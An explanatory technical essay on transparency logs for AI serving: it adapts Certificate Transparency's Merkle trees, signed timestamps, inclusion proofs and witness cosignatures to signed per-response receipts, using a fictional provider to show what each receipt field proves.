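# Signed receipts that tie each AI response to a logged serving configuration

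## What a receipt adds to a public log, and how Certificate Transparency works

An AI provider can record every version of a model it puts into service in a configuration log, a public list that the provider can extend but not edit. Each configuration entry describes one serving configuration, meaning everything that shapes a deployed model's answers: its weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), the numerical precision, the sampling defaults, the filters, the tools and the rules that route a request to one model or another. An entry usually holds hashes of these parts, short fingerprints that stand in for the originals, plus a label and a date. The provider can thus commit to exact weights and an exact prompt while keeping both secret.

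Suppose a user asked such a service a question on Tuesday afternoon and kept the answer. The user can download the whole log and still not know which logged configuration produced it. The date narrows the search, but a provider can run several configurations in the same hour, such as an old one being phased out, a new one on trial with a few percent of the traffic, and a cheaper one for busy periods. If the answer turns out to be badly wrong, and the log shows that the provider added a configuration with lower numerical precision on Monday, the user can suspect that configuration but can't confirm that it produced the answer.

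A receipt is a short signed statement that accompanies one response and links it to the log. It names one configuration entry and a snapshot of the log that contains the entry. The user can look the entry up and compare findings with other people whose receipts name the same one. The provider cannot later attribute the response to another configuration without contradicting its own signed statement.

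The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates that identify websites. Its designers solved a similar problem with standard tools: hashes, signatures and a tree.

### Hashes, signatures and the Merkle tree

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, changing a single bit gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share an output. A 32-byte hash can therefore identify a one-terabyte file of model weights.

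A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed the message, but not that the message is true.

The Merkle tree extends the hash from one file to a growing list. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the first specification of the system, gives the rules. The log operator hashes each entry with a zero byte in front to produce a leaf. The operator then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs, hashes each pair with a byte of value one in front, and repeats this level by level until only one hash, the root, remains. The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry. The number of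 entries need not be a power of two. With six entries, for example, the first four form one subtree and the last two form another.

Here is the tree for a configuration log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. The label h45 means the hash that covers entries 4 and 5.

```
                          root
                /                      \
            h0123                      h4567
           /     \                    /     \
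        h01       h23              h45       h67
       /   \     /   \            /   \     /   \
      h0   h1   h2   h3          h4   h5   h6   h7
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The signed result is called a tree head, or a checkpoint in some software. It commits the operator to all eight entries and their order.

Suppose the receipt for Tuesday's answer names entry 5. The user has the text of entry 5 and a tree head for size eight, and wants to know whether the entry really sits in the log that this tree head describes. An inclusion proof settles the question with three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. Writing H for the hash function and | for joining two strings of bytes, the user's software does the following:

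1. It hashes the entry: h5 = H(0x00 | entry 5).
2. It adds the neighbouring leaf from the proof: h45 = H(0x01 | h4 | h5).
3. It adds the hash of the next pair: h4567 = H(0x01 | h45 | h67).
4. It adds the hash of the other half of the tree: root = H(0x01 | h0123 | h4567).

If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, entry 5 is in the log. The hashes must be joined in the correct order, which here depends on the entry's number in binary. Five is 101. Starting from the right, each digit gives the side for the next supplied hash, with 1 for left and 0 for right, so h4 goes on the left, h67 on the right and h0123 on the left.

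The software doesn't need the other seven entries. If a provider changed entry 5 after signing the tree head, h5 would change, and so would h45 and every hash above it. To keep the proof valid, the provider would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do in practice. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs 20 hashes and a log of about a billion needs 30.

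A consistency proof, unlike an inclusion proof, covers two snapshots of the log. It shows that the operator got from the earlier to the later one only by adding entries at the end. Suppose the user kept last week's tree head, when the log had six entries, and now receives the tree head for eight. The proof consists of h0123, h45 and h67. The software rebuilds the old root from the first two, as H(0x01 | h0123 | h45). To rebuild the new root, it hashes h45 with h67, then hashes h0123 with the result. Both roots must match their signed tree heads. If the provider had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the two roots would require different values of h0123, so no list of hashes would satisfy both. For a log of n entries, a consistency proof contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes.

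### How certificates get into the logs

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. The signer is a certificate authority, one of a set of organisations that browsers trust. A careless or compromised authority can issue a certificate for a domain to someone who does not own it. Browsers would accept the false certificate, and the domain's owner might never see it. Certificate Transparency makes false certificates visible because browsers refuse certificates that come without evidence of logging, but it does not stop an authority from issuing them.

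The authority first sends the log a precertificate, a version of the planned certificate with a deliberate defect so that no browser can accept it. The log's server checks that the precertificate leads back to an authority it accepts and returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), the log operator's signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. The authority puts the SCTs from several logs into the final certificate and issues it. The precertificate is needed because the log has to sign the certificate's contents before the certificate can contain the log's signature. The website then presents the certificate and SCTs together in every new connection, which requires no special software on its side. A website can also send SCTs separately while it sets up the connection, but few servers support this.

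An SCT in the 2013 format has five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | the version of the protocol |
| Log ID | the SHA-256 hash of the log's public key |
| Timestamp | the time of issue, in milliseconds since the start of 1970 |
| Extensions | room for later additions, empty in the original design |
| Signature | the log's signature over the version, the timestamp, the extensions and the certificate's contents |

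An SCT contains neither the certificate nor a pointer to it. The browser already has the certificate, so it rebuilds the signed bytes from the certificate and the SCT's other fields, then checks the signature against them. This check fails if the SCT is attached to the wrong certificate.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised the format, replaced the hashed key with a registered identifier and let websites send inclusion proofs along with the SCTs. It formally supersedes the 2013 version, but Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* admits logs that follow the 2013 specification or a newer design, the static log, which publishes its tree as plain files. The 2013 fields are the better starting point for anyone who wants to copy a format that has been heavily used for years.

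The fixed time in the log's promise is called the maximum merge delay. Within it, the operator must add the new entry to the tree, compute the new root and sign it. The delay means an authority does not have to wait while the log updates its tree, and operators usually set it at 24 hours. An operator may also answer requests with a tree head as old as the merge delay, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that time, or two days under the usual setting, before anyone reading the log could find it.

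Log operators have not always met the promised merge delay. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded it, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log. Aas was explaining why Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority that also runs logs, was moving to static logs. A static log holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree with others that arrived at about the same time, and only then returns the SCT, which includes the entry's position in an extension. Certificate authorities wait slightly longer for the SCT, but this normally eliminates the merge delay. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, pointed out that an operator could still assign the position first and publish the entry a little later, so Chrome caps the merge delay of static logs at one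 minute.

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires embedded SCTs from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three SCTs for a longer-lived one. At least two of the SCTs must come from different operators. Chrome rejects a publicly trusted certificate that doesn't meet these requirements, and it can check them without contacting a log. Requesting an inclusion proof from a log would reveal to its operator which website the user was visiting, so Laurie and colleagues prefer that the website send the proof. According to the certificate authority DigiCert, Chrome's rules also required the authorities it trusts to log every publicly trusted certificate in at least one log by June 15, 2026.

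A log is useful only if someone reads it, and monitors do this. A monitor fetches the latest tree head, checks its signature, downloads every new entry, confirms that the entries produce the signed root, and looks through them for certificates it did not expect. It has to download every entry because, as transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains, a log's search service cannot prove that it returned all the matches. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial monitor, counts 127.4 billion entries across 84 active logs and 115 archived or read-only ones. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how Chrome's security team used the logs after hijacks of domains under the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. After blocking the unauthorised certificates, the team used the logs to find and block certificates for other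 affected organisations.

### From certificates to AI responses

Most of the roles carry over to an AI service:

| Certificate Transparency | AI serving |
|---|---|
| The authority submits a certificate | The provider writes a configuration entry before it rolls out a change |
| A log operator maintains the tree | The provider, or an outside host, maintains the configuration log |
| The log issues an SCT | The serving system issues a receipt |
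| The website presents the certificate and its SCTs | The provider's server returns the response and its receipt |
| The browser checks the SCTs | The client (an app, a software library or a customer's own system) checks the receipt |
| Domain owners and other monitors read the log | Auditors, researchers and customers read the log |

The last two rows overstate the benefits. Certificate authorities log their certificates because a few browsers reject unlogged ones. No comparable intermediary exists between AI providers and their users, so someone with bargaining power, perhaps a large customer or a regulator, would have to insist on receipts before a provider faced any consequence for omitting one.

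Monitors of a configuration log would have trouble checking whether its entries are correct. In a certificate log, the owner of a domain knows which certificates they ordered and can spot any others. transparency.dev compares this with a log of firmware, the software built into a device, where anyone can rebuild the program from its source code and check whether the hash matches. Neither test works for a configuration entry that contains hashes of secret weights and a secret prompt. An outsider can see that the provider changed the prompt on Monday and left the weights alone, which is useful, but only someone with access to the files can confirm that the hashes describe what the provider meant to deploy. Monitors could read the whole log on an ordinary laptop, since even a hundred changes a day for ten years would produce only 365,000 entries.

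Three differences between certificates and AI responses matter more than these, because each of them forces a change in the design.

One certificate serves millions of connections, so an authority can collect its SCTs once, at issue, and wait a second or two for them. A receipt that covered only the configuration would take just as little work, but anyone could then copy it from one response to another. The signature therefore has to cover the response as well, and the provider has to produce a new one each time while the user waits. Logging every response would be impractical, because a service that gave a billion answers a day would pass the 127.4 billion entries of all those certificate logs in about 128 days. It would also publish a trace of each conversation. So the log lists configurations, which change slowly, and the receipt carries whatever is particular to the response. The provider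 can use the same inclusion proof for every response as long as the configuration and the tree head stay the same.

The provider writes the entries and, in many designs, also runs the log. Certificate Transparency allows a certificate authority to do both (Let's Encrypt submits certificates to its own logs), but Chrome requires SCTs from two operators, so an authority cannot rely only on its own logs. Laurie and colleagues explain in the 2021 specification that an authority and a log that collude can hide a bad certificate for a time, and that each additional log makes this harder. They also concede that an operator can defeat the audits by showing different people different histories of the same log, called a split view, and that users must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party. When the provider runs the log, there is no third party, so a second signature from the same company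 adds very little.

Certificates are moving towards this arrangement, which gives AI providers a design to copy. The forum post *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* describes a scheme in which each authority builds its own log, containing only what it has issued. The log is then no longer independent of the authority, so the resulting draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), relies on outside parties. They check that the authority runs its log correctly and add their own signatures, called cosignatures, to its snapshots. An AI provider that runs its own configuration log needs similar outside parties, known as witnesses.

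A browser that has a certificate has everything the log signed, so it can recompute the signed bytes and detect any mismatch by itself. A response doesn't record which configuration produced it, and this is the hardest difference to design around. Two configurations can produce the same sentence, and one configuration with random sampling can produce a different sentence each time. The user's software can verify that entry 5 is in the log, that the log has only grown, and that the provider signed this response together with the number 5. But it can't derive the number from the response, so the user has to trust the signer to give the right one. A reseller with its own signing key can swap in a cheaper model and still sign the entry number of the expensive one.

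## Choosing what the receipt says

Take a fictional provider, Larch, whose configuration log holds 10,000 entries, numbered 0 to 9,999. Entry 7,311 dates from 3 August 2026 and describes a model that Larch sells as larch-large. It contains hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the filter and the tool definitions, and it gives the numerical precision and the sampling defaults in plain text. Larch has added 2,688 entries since then but still serves this one, because it runs many configurations side by side for trials, regions and particular customers. On Tuesday 1 December a user sends larch-large a 40-page lease and asks whether it allows subletting. The answer arrives with this receipt:

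```
version        receipt/1
log            larch.example/configurations
entry          7311
entry hash     5d1f8a0c93be27e46a40f7d218c95b3ee07a6d41b52c9f083f86d1ea7c04b913
tree size      10000
root hash      c28e4b710fa963d5b7160e9a42dd85f391c3a70b6e58fd24d40b1286a9f7e35c
request hash   08b3d96fe1745ac23c9f0b84dd62a71e576ef0c9aa138d45f20e7b6194c85d3a
response hash  f6417ce25b90ad3887d2c16e04fb39a5ce8510d7693af24b1ed70c96b8452fa0
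client nonce   9ae40d72c6b5183f70fe29ab14d38c65
time           2026-12-01T15:42:07Z
key            2026-q4-03
signature      3b7fe215a8c40d965e21f7ba90d3684cd71ab5e026f98c43b40e7d18cf5269a3
               1c86d0f74ea35b92f80d61c7a5392eb4680fd17c93bea256e74c0b892ad5f301
```

The hashes and the signature are invented but have realistic lengths. The signature covers every line above it. The version specifies the layout and the algorithms, and the log line identifies the list that the number 7,311 refers to. Each remaining line prevents a particular failure, which is easiest to see by leaving that line out.

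### What fails without each field

Without the log entry's number and hash, the receipt would prove only that Larch signed an answer, which the user probably already believed. Either could serve as the reference to the entry. The number is short, and an inclusion proof needs it to put the hashes in the right order, but it is ambiguous unless the version of the log is specified. The hash identifies the entry's exact text, but a user with only the hash would have to search the log for the entry. With both, the user's software can start the inclusion proof from the hash without downloading the entry.

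A provider could also put the configuration in the receipt. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) proposes a receipt that contains the generator's identity and parameters, along with hashes of the input and output. Users can read it without a log, but the provider can't include a secret system prompt, and receipts held by thousands of separate users don't form a public, dated list of changes.

The tree size and root hash identify the tree head. If the receipt had only the entry's number, Larch could serve an unlogged configuration on Tuesday, sign the next free number, 10,000, and decide on Friday what to write there. Adding the entry hash would force Larch to settle the text on Tuesday, but Larch could still keep the entry out of the log until someone complained. The root hash commits Larch to a list that already contained the entry when Larch signed the receipt. Users can also compare root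 hashes with one another in case Larch keeps two versions of the log.

The request hash matters most when an intermediary sits between the user and the provider. Suppose the user reaches Larch through a reseller, which cuts the 40-page lease to ten pages to save money. Larch answers from the ten pages it received and signs that answer. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes signing AI responses much as mail servers sign email. Flores points out that without a hash of the request, every check on Larch's answer would pass. With the hash, the user's software finds that Larch answered a different request. Intermediaries often add instructions or retrieved documents for good reasons, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. Flores therefore has the software report the mismatch but still accept the response as the provider's.

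*AEX* (Guan, 2026), a similar extension for existing AI interfaces, lets the client choose which parts of the request the hash covers. A company whose own gateway adds a tracking number to each request can exclude that number. In one of the three modes, the hash also records which of the chosen parts were absent, so a gateway can't secretly add, for example, a temperature setting the user never sent.

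A receipt without a hash of the response would match any answer. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a format that omits this hash. The format records whether a system allowed or blocked a request, and a hash of the request is enough for that.

The user's software generates a nonce, a random value used only once, and sends it with the question. Without it, Larch or the reseller could store Monday's answer to a common question and reuse it on Tuesday with Monday's receipt. The hashes would match and the signature would be valid, even if Larch had withdrawn that configuration overnight. Flores explains that the client has to choose the value because it couldn't tell whether a number chosen by the provider belonged to somebody else's exchange. Under the proposal, every request, including a retry, gets a fresh nonce of at least 128 random bits.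 This rules out shared caches that store an answer together with its receipt. Larch could still reuse the text, but it would have to sign a new receipt, and an honest receipt would name the entry that originally produced the answer.

The time lets the user tell whether the response came before or after another event, such as the theft of a signing key. Flores treats earlier signatures as valid when a provider retires a key in the ordinary way, but rejects all of a key's signatures if it may have been stolen, because a thief can write any date. Even without a theft, the time is only Larch's own statement. The user's software can compare it with its own clock when the receipt arrives, and Flores recommends allowing a difference of five minutes either way. Someone who sees the receipt a year later can't repeat that comparison, but can still use the root hash to establish an earliest date, because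 nobody could have computed this log's root before Larch had settled the text of entry 9,999.

A service with a single signing key could omit the key identifier, but Larch signs on many servers and replaces its keys regularly. Without the identifier, the user's software would have to try every key, and if none worked, it couldn't tell a forged receipt from one signed with a key it had not yet downloaded. The software may use the identifier only to select among keys it already accepts as Larch's. Flores warns that if the receipt could also determine whose keys to use, a receipt properly signed by another company would pass. Chueayen's format includes the whole public key in the receipt, and that key must likewise match one the user obtained elsewhere.

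Finally, without the signature, anyone who could change the answer could also change the receipt to match, and Larch could deny having issued it. Signing only some of the lines would be nearly as bad. If the signature covered the response hash but not the entry, the reseller could put an expensive configuration's entry number on an answer from a cheaper one.

### What an outsider can confirm

Signing a receipt makes Larch answerable for every line in it but doesn't guarantee that the lines are true. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) gives the most careful account of this difference. AIR is a draft format for receipts that a model server signs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code was loaded. Tsyrulnikov warns that SCITT, a related framework for logging signed statements,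 uses "receipt" to mean a log's inclusion proof.

An AIR receipt has 16 required claims, and the draft sorts them by what it would take to confirm them:

| Trust class | Required claims |
|---|---|
| Self-asserted: only the server's signature stands behind it | issuer, time, receipt identifier, format profile, model name, model version, policy version, sequence number, running time, peak memory, security mode |
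| Externally corroborable: someone who holds the right file, text or reference value can compare | model hash, request hash, response hash |
| Attestation-corroborable: someone has to obtain and verify the hardware's attestation first | hash of the attestation document, hardware measurements |

The receipt also has two optional claims. One is a nonce, which only the party that supplied it can check. The other names the method for hashing the model and is self-asserted.

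The client thus has to trust the server for 11 of the 16 claims. One of these is the security mode, which is either "production" or "evaluation". An earlier version of the underlying standard let a device state its own security level, but the working group removed that claim because it proved nothing. AIR keeps a weaker version that can only count against the server. A client in production use rejects receipts marked "evaluation", but does not trust a receipt more for being marked "production".

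The same sorting applied to Larch's receipt, which involves no special hardware, gives this:

| Lines | What an outsider can confirm |
|---|---|
| entry, entry hash | anyone can confirm that the log contains the entry, but only Larch knows whether it produced the answer |
| tree size, root hash | anyone can compare them with the log's signed tree head |
| request hash, response hash | anyone who holds the exact request and response can recompute them |
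| client nonce | only the client that sent it can recognise it |
| time | self-asserted, apart from the client's clock on arrival and the earliest date set by the root hash |
| key | anyone can look it up among Larch's published keys |

The first row matters most because its entry belongs to two classes at once. Tsyrulnikov faces the same difficulty with the model hash. He calls it externally corroborable because a client can compare it with a known value, but adds that a match doesn't prove that the server loaded or ran that model. If the server hashes the files it actually loads, the comparison catches an honest mistake, such as deploying an old build, but it can't catch a server that copies the expected hash into every receipt. Larch's number 7,311 has the same weakness. If the attested program inside a TEE hashed the weights as it loaded them and derived the number from the result, the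 entry would move into the third class.

Naming a log entry covers more than AIR's model hash. The hash identifies the stored files, so it stays the same if the server converts them to a lower precision while loading. Entry 7,311 includes the precision, the system prompt and the sampling defaults. AIR's current version has no separate claims for the last two but lists them as candidates for a future version. The draft notes that a client could reject unexpected sampling settings but generally couldn't confirm them by rerunning the request, because production hardware doesn't reproduce a computation bit for bit.

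Anyone who obtains a receipt can hash likely questions until one matches, and can guess a short, predictable answer in only a few attempts. Tsyrulnikov proposes mixing a secret random value, called a salt, into each hash. People who have the text but not the salt can then no longer check the hash, so the provider has to give the salt to every auditor who needs it. The draft suggests the nonce as one possible salt, but the receipt includes the nonce, so it would protect only hashes that circulate without the receipt. Larch's users would need a second random value that stays out of the receipt.

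### When several models and tools produce one answer

Most AI services sell models under an alias, a name such as larch-large that the provider can point at new weights at any time. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a legal software company that tests its contract summaries on an alias called contract-pro-latest. Two months after launch, a summary presents an indemnity as unconditional although the contract contains an exception. A record of the request shows that the alias pointed to a version of 18 April, while the company had tested a version of 2 March. The record also rules out a fallback (a switch to another model after the first one fails) and a downgrade to slower capacity. The engineers could not have determined any of this from the alias alone.

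An entry that contains the hash of one set of weights avoids this, because Larch can't point it at anything else. But an entry can be as vague as an alias. If entry 7,311 described a router and the three models behind it, the receipt would prove only that one of the three models answered. Flores advises providers to register a separate name for each fixed set of weights, since a substitution among variants that share a name would go undetected. The same rule suits a configuration log, but it doesn't settle how to describe an answer that passed through a router, a fallback model, two tools and a safety filter.

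Larch could log one entry for every full combination. With 4 models, 3 system prompts, 2 levels of precision, 5 sets of tools and 2 filters, there would be up to 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 240 combinations, and replacing one filter would require up to 120 new entries. A hundred such changes a day could bring the log to 43.8 million entries in ten years. An inclusion proof would still need only 26 hashes, but monitors would have to read many near-identical entries. The advantages are that each receipt needs only one number and that Larch has to log a combination before it can serve it.

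The alternative is to log the 16 parts separately and put a list of entries into each receipt. Adding a filter then requires one new entry. The list can also show what happened during the request, such as a second model taking over after the first failed, which a single number chosen in advance can't do. But every item needs its own inclusion proof, and Larch could combine logged parts in a way it never tested. It could also leave an item out without making the receipt look less valid.

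For a service like Larch's, one log entry per combination is the better default, with the receipt listing several entries only when more than one configuration helped produce the text. If a request falls back to a smaller model, the receipt points to that model's entry (entry 7,305, for example). If one model drafts the answer and another rewrites it, the receipt lists both entries in order. Larch would log only the combinations it uses, which should be far fewer than 240.

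Larch can't vouch for steps that other companies run, so those steps need their own signatures. In Guan's scheme, a gateway that rewrites a request signs a statement containing the hashes of the request it received and the one it passed on. These statements must form an unbroken chain from the user's request to the one the model answered, and a second chain can cover changes to the response. If the user's software required a complete chain, the reseller that shortened the lease would have to sign for the change. The user would then know who changed the request, but not whether the change was reasonable.

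Tools raise a similar problem. Larch can log that web search was switched on, but not which software the search company was running. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call from an AI agent should sign the receipt, because it handles the call directly and doesn't depend on the agent's operator, who may have reasons to misdescribe the call. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, which makes it safe to publish in a shared log.

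### What services record today

Schmalbach's proposed route receipt records the path one request took. It has ten required fields. Four hold the format version, a receipt identifier, a request identifier and the time. Five more show whether the model name was fixed or movable, whether a fallback occurred, whether a safety system intervened, which class of region handled the request, and whether the answer was complete. The tenth lists whatever the provider has withheld, with a reason for each item. Optional fields cover the requested and the actual model, the service tier, the reasoning effort, the tools, any shortening of the input, and the chain of providers.

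Two of the schema's ideas would improve Larch's receipt. It records absences explicitly, so a provider writes "no fallback" instead of leaving the field out, and it requires the provider to declare each omission. But the schema has no signature and no hash of the request or the response, so it can't settle a dispute between a provider and a customer. Naming the actual model is also optional, and each of the five status fields accepts "unknown", so a provider could issue a valid route receipt that revealed almost nothing about the route.

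The paper also surveys the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as it stood on 29 April 2026:

| Platform | What its documentation covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | service tier, web searches and citations, data-residency settings | the version behind an alias, a general record of fallbacks |
| Anthropic API | service tier, web searches, results and citations | the version behind an alias, the full fallback path |
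| Amazon Bedrock | service tier, the model its prompt router chose | a trace of tool searches, the region for each request |
| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | fixed and movable model names, thinking budget, routing settings | a record of the route served |
| Microsoft Foundry | notices of model changes, router modes | a record of the route for each answer |
| OpenRouter, a reseller of many providers' models | routing and fallback settings, the model used after a fallback | a trace of tool searches, a single combined receipt |
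| vLLM, open-source serving software | settings and logs that the operator can see | a record that travels with the answer |
| SGLang, open-source serving software | settings and metrics that the operator can see | a record that travels with the answer |

None of the eight documented a portable record of the full route for each answer. Schmalbach read documentation but did not test the live services, so the table shows what customers could expect to receive, not how often aliases moved or fallbacks occurred. The table does suggest that providers already collect much of what a receipt needs.

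No AI provider is known to send receipts that name an entry in a public configuration log. The closest working service is Phala, which runs a gateway inside a TEE and forwards requests to models in other protected machines. According to Phala's *Receipt*, customers can fetch a signed record for each response. The record gives the requested model, the time, a key identifier and an ordered list of events, with hashes of the request as the gateway received it and as the gateway forwarded it, and corresponding hashes for the response. Customers can compare these hashes to see whether the gateway changed the request or the response.

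The record names a session instead of a log entry. The session is a separate document that describes the machine behind the gateway and includes a claim about where the model's weights came from. Phala labels each claim as hardware proof, the verifier's own derivation or a provider's assertion, much as Tsyrulnikov's classes do. Phala's *Verify a Response* warns that an event in the receipt alone is only the gateway's assertion. Customers need a list of approved releases, obtained independently, to establish that the gateway ran reviewed software.

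A public log could supply such a list. A session's identifier is a hash of its contents, so Phala can't quietly alter a session identified in a receipt. But Phala's public list shows only current sessions, and the receipt has no field for a tree head, so a customer can't use the receipt to see what Phala was running last month or when that changed. Phala could fix much of this by adding each session's hash to an append-only log and including a tree head in the receipt.

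## Linking the receipt to the log

Larch's receipt gives the number and hash of entry 7,311, and the size and root hash of a log with 10,000 entries, but it contains no evidence that the entry is in that log. Larch could have signed a receipt pairing any entry with any root hash, and software that had only the receipt couldn't detect a mismatch. Something else has to link the entry to the log, and the method chosen determines what the user's software can verify offline, meaning without contacting Larch or the log when the answer arrives.

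Larch can promise to log the entry, attach a full inclusion proof, refer to a proof the client already has, or write the signing key into the configuration entry.

### A promise to log the entry

The simplest link works like a signed certificate timestamp. Larch writes the text of a new entry, signs a promise that the entry will appear in the log within 24 hours, and starts serving the configuration at once. Every receipt includes the promise. Larch adds the entry to the log later that day.

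While offline, the client can confirm only that Larch signed the promise. The receipt can't include a root hash that covers the entry, because Larch hasn't computed one yet. To check that Larch kept its promise, the client has to store the receipt and ask for an inclusion proof after the deadline. If Larch can't supply one, its own signature is evidence against it. Laurie and colleagues designed the check to happen later so that a slow network or a firewall wouldn't hold up the browser. But an app that has already shown the answer has little reason to check a day later, and Larch faces no consequences for breaking a promise that nobody checks.

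Their 2021 specification already offers certificate authorities a way around this. If a log adds a certificate immediately, it should return a tree head and an inclusion proof along with the SCT, and the authority can embed all three in the certificate. The SCT is still compulsory but the proof is optional, so a browser can't count on receiving the proof.

### A full proof with every receipt

Larch can avoid the promise by adding the entry first and sending the proof with the answer. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (December 2025) applies this approach to a website where people look up each other's public keys for age, a file-encryption program. A dishonest operator could give out a false key for one person and read files meant for that person. To make that detectable, the server adds each new key to a public log, waits until a published tree head covers it, and only then makes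 the key available for lookup. Every lookup returns the key and a proof. The log and its safeguards took fewer than 500 lines of code.

The proofs follow a format called tlog-proof (for "transparency log") from C2SP, a project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software. For entry 7,311 a proof would look like this, with descriptions in place of most of the long strings:

```
c2sp.org/tlog-proof@v1
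index 7311
(14 hashes, one per line)

larch.example/configurations
10000
wo5LcQ+pY9W3Fg6aQt2F85HDpwtuWP0k1AsShqn341w=

— larch.example/configurations (Larch's signature)
— witness-a.example (cosignature)
— witness-b.example (cosignature)
```

The lines just above the second blank line give the log's name, size and root hash, which is the hash from Larch's receipt in a more compact notation. These lines and the signatures below them form the tree head. The lines at the top contain the inclusion proof. An optional field, absent here, can hold application-specific data.

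The client's software verifies the inclusion proof, checks the signatures against public keys it already has, and confirms that the size and root match the receipt. It does all of this without contacting anyone. In an earlier talk, *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda called such a proof a "spicy signature" because software can use it wherever it would use an ordinary digital signature.

### Witnesses and the client's policy

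With only Larch's signature on the tree head, the proof has a gap. Larch could keep a second log for this one user, also with 10,000 entries but with a different entry 7,311. The keyserver closes the gap with witnesses, outside parties that cosign a tree head after checking that it extends the last one they saw. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the exchange, which for Larch would go as follows:

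1. Larch sends the witness its new tree head, the size of the last tree head that this witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks Larch's signature and compares the old size with its own records. If they differ, it replies with the size it has on file, so that Larch can send the right proof.
3. The witness verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the root must be the same as before.
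4. The witness saves the new tree head and returns a cosignature that includes the time.

The witness has to compare the tree heads and save the new one in a single operation. Otherwise, when two requests arrive together, it could sign the newer tree head and then save the older one, leaving it with no record of the latest entries covered by its signature.

A witness takes few resources to run because it stores one tree head per log and never reads the entries. According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, its cosignature means that the signed version of the log was the largest consistent one it had observed as of the stated time. The cosignature is therefore not evidence that an entry is accurate.

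The client's policy determines whose cosignatures count. The policy that comes with the keyserver's software lists the log's public key and the keys of three witnesses, and requires cosignatures from any two. The witnesses are TrustFabric (a team at Google), the VPN company Mullvad, and Valsorda's own company, Geomys. When the server makes a new tree head, it contacts all three at once and publishes as soon as two have replied, which adds less than a second. People who look up a key later don't wait for this. Larch's users wouldn't wait either, since millions of answers can share one tree head.

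Two of three is a good threshold because any two pairs of witnesses share a member. To get clients to accept two conflicting histories, Larch would need a witness that signed both, and an honest witness refuses. If clients accept any 3 of 10 witnesses, however, Larch could show one history to three witnesses and a different one to three others, and all six would have followed the rules. To prevent this, Valsorda proposes giving the log's monitors cosignatures from at least 8 of the 10, because any group of eight includes at least one member of any group of three. In general, if clients require cosignatures from k of n witnesses, monitors need them from n − k + 1.

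This reasoning assumes honest witnesses. The keyserver's policy is weaker than it looks because Geomys runs both the log and one of the witnesses. A dishonest operator could sign both histories with its own witness, show one to Google and the other to Mullvad, and satisfy the policy for both. Larch should therefore not count any witness it runs itself.

Monitors also need the time in the cosignature, because an operator could hide a new entry by sending them an old tree head with valid cosignatures. The keyserver publishes a new tree head every day even if nobody has added a key, so it is suspicious if a monitor receives one from last week.

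A client that receives a full proof with enough cosignatures can conclude offline that Larch had logged entry 7,311 before signing the receipt, and that the required witnesses had checked a history containing the entry. The client can't conclude that the entry is still current. If Larch had added an entry in November to withdraw configuration 7,311, the proof would still pass in December. Valsorda acknowledges the same limit for the keyserver, where a proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is the owner's latest.

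Certificates are moving toward a similar design. Under the July 2026 draft of Merkle Tree Certificates from the IETF, a certificate authority logs the contents of each certificate before issuing it. The certificate then contains an inclusion proof and cosignatures instead of SCTs. One round of cosignatures covers everything the authority has added since the last round. The draft estimates that a very large authority with a new tree head every two seconds would cover about 2,500 certificates per round. The design is still changing, and the IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists version 08, dated 1 November 2026, as a working group document.

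### Logging before serving

Larch can do without promises because it decides when a configuration goes live. Logging and cosigning take about a second, which is negligible compared with the time Larch already needs to load the model onto its servers and test it. The deployment system automatically withholds traffic from a configuration until it has an inclusion proof with enough cosignatures. This doesn't slow down rollbacks, because returning to an earlier configuration requires no new entry.

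An urgent change to a new configuration is harder. Suppose Larch learns at 3 a.m. that a certain phrase makes larch-large reveal its users' private documents. Engineers write a filter in ten minutes, but two of the three witnesses are offline, so Larch can't produce a tree head that clients will accept. Larch must then leave the leak open, shut the model down or break the rule.

Larch can make this less likely by logging emergency configurations in advance, such as one with every tool switched off and one with the strictest filter, so that it can switch to them without waiting. It can also use more witnesses. A policy that requires three of five witnesses still works when two are offline, and any two groups of three share at least one witness.

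If that isn't enough, Larch could sign a promise to log the configuration within an hour, which is better than leaving an unexplained gap. It could also mark the affected receipts, so that strict clients can reject them and others can check back later. The later log entry should state when the configuration went live. Monitors could then count how often Larch used the exception and notice if it became routine.

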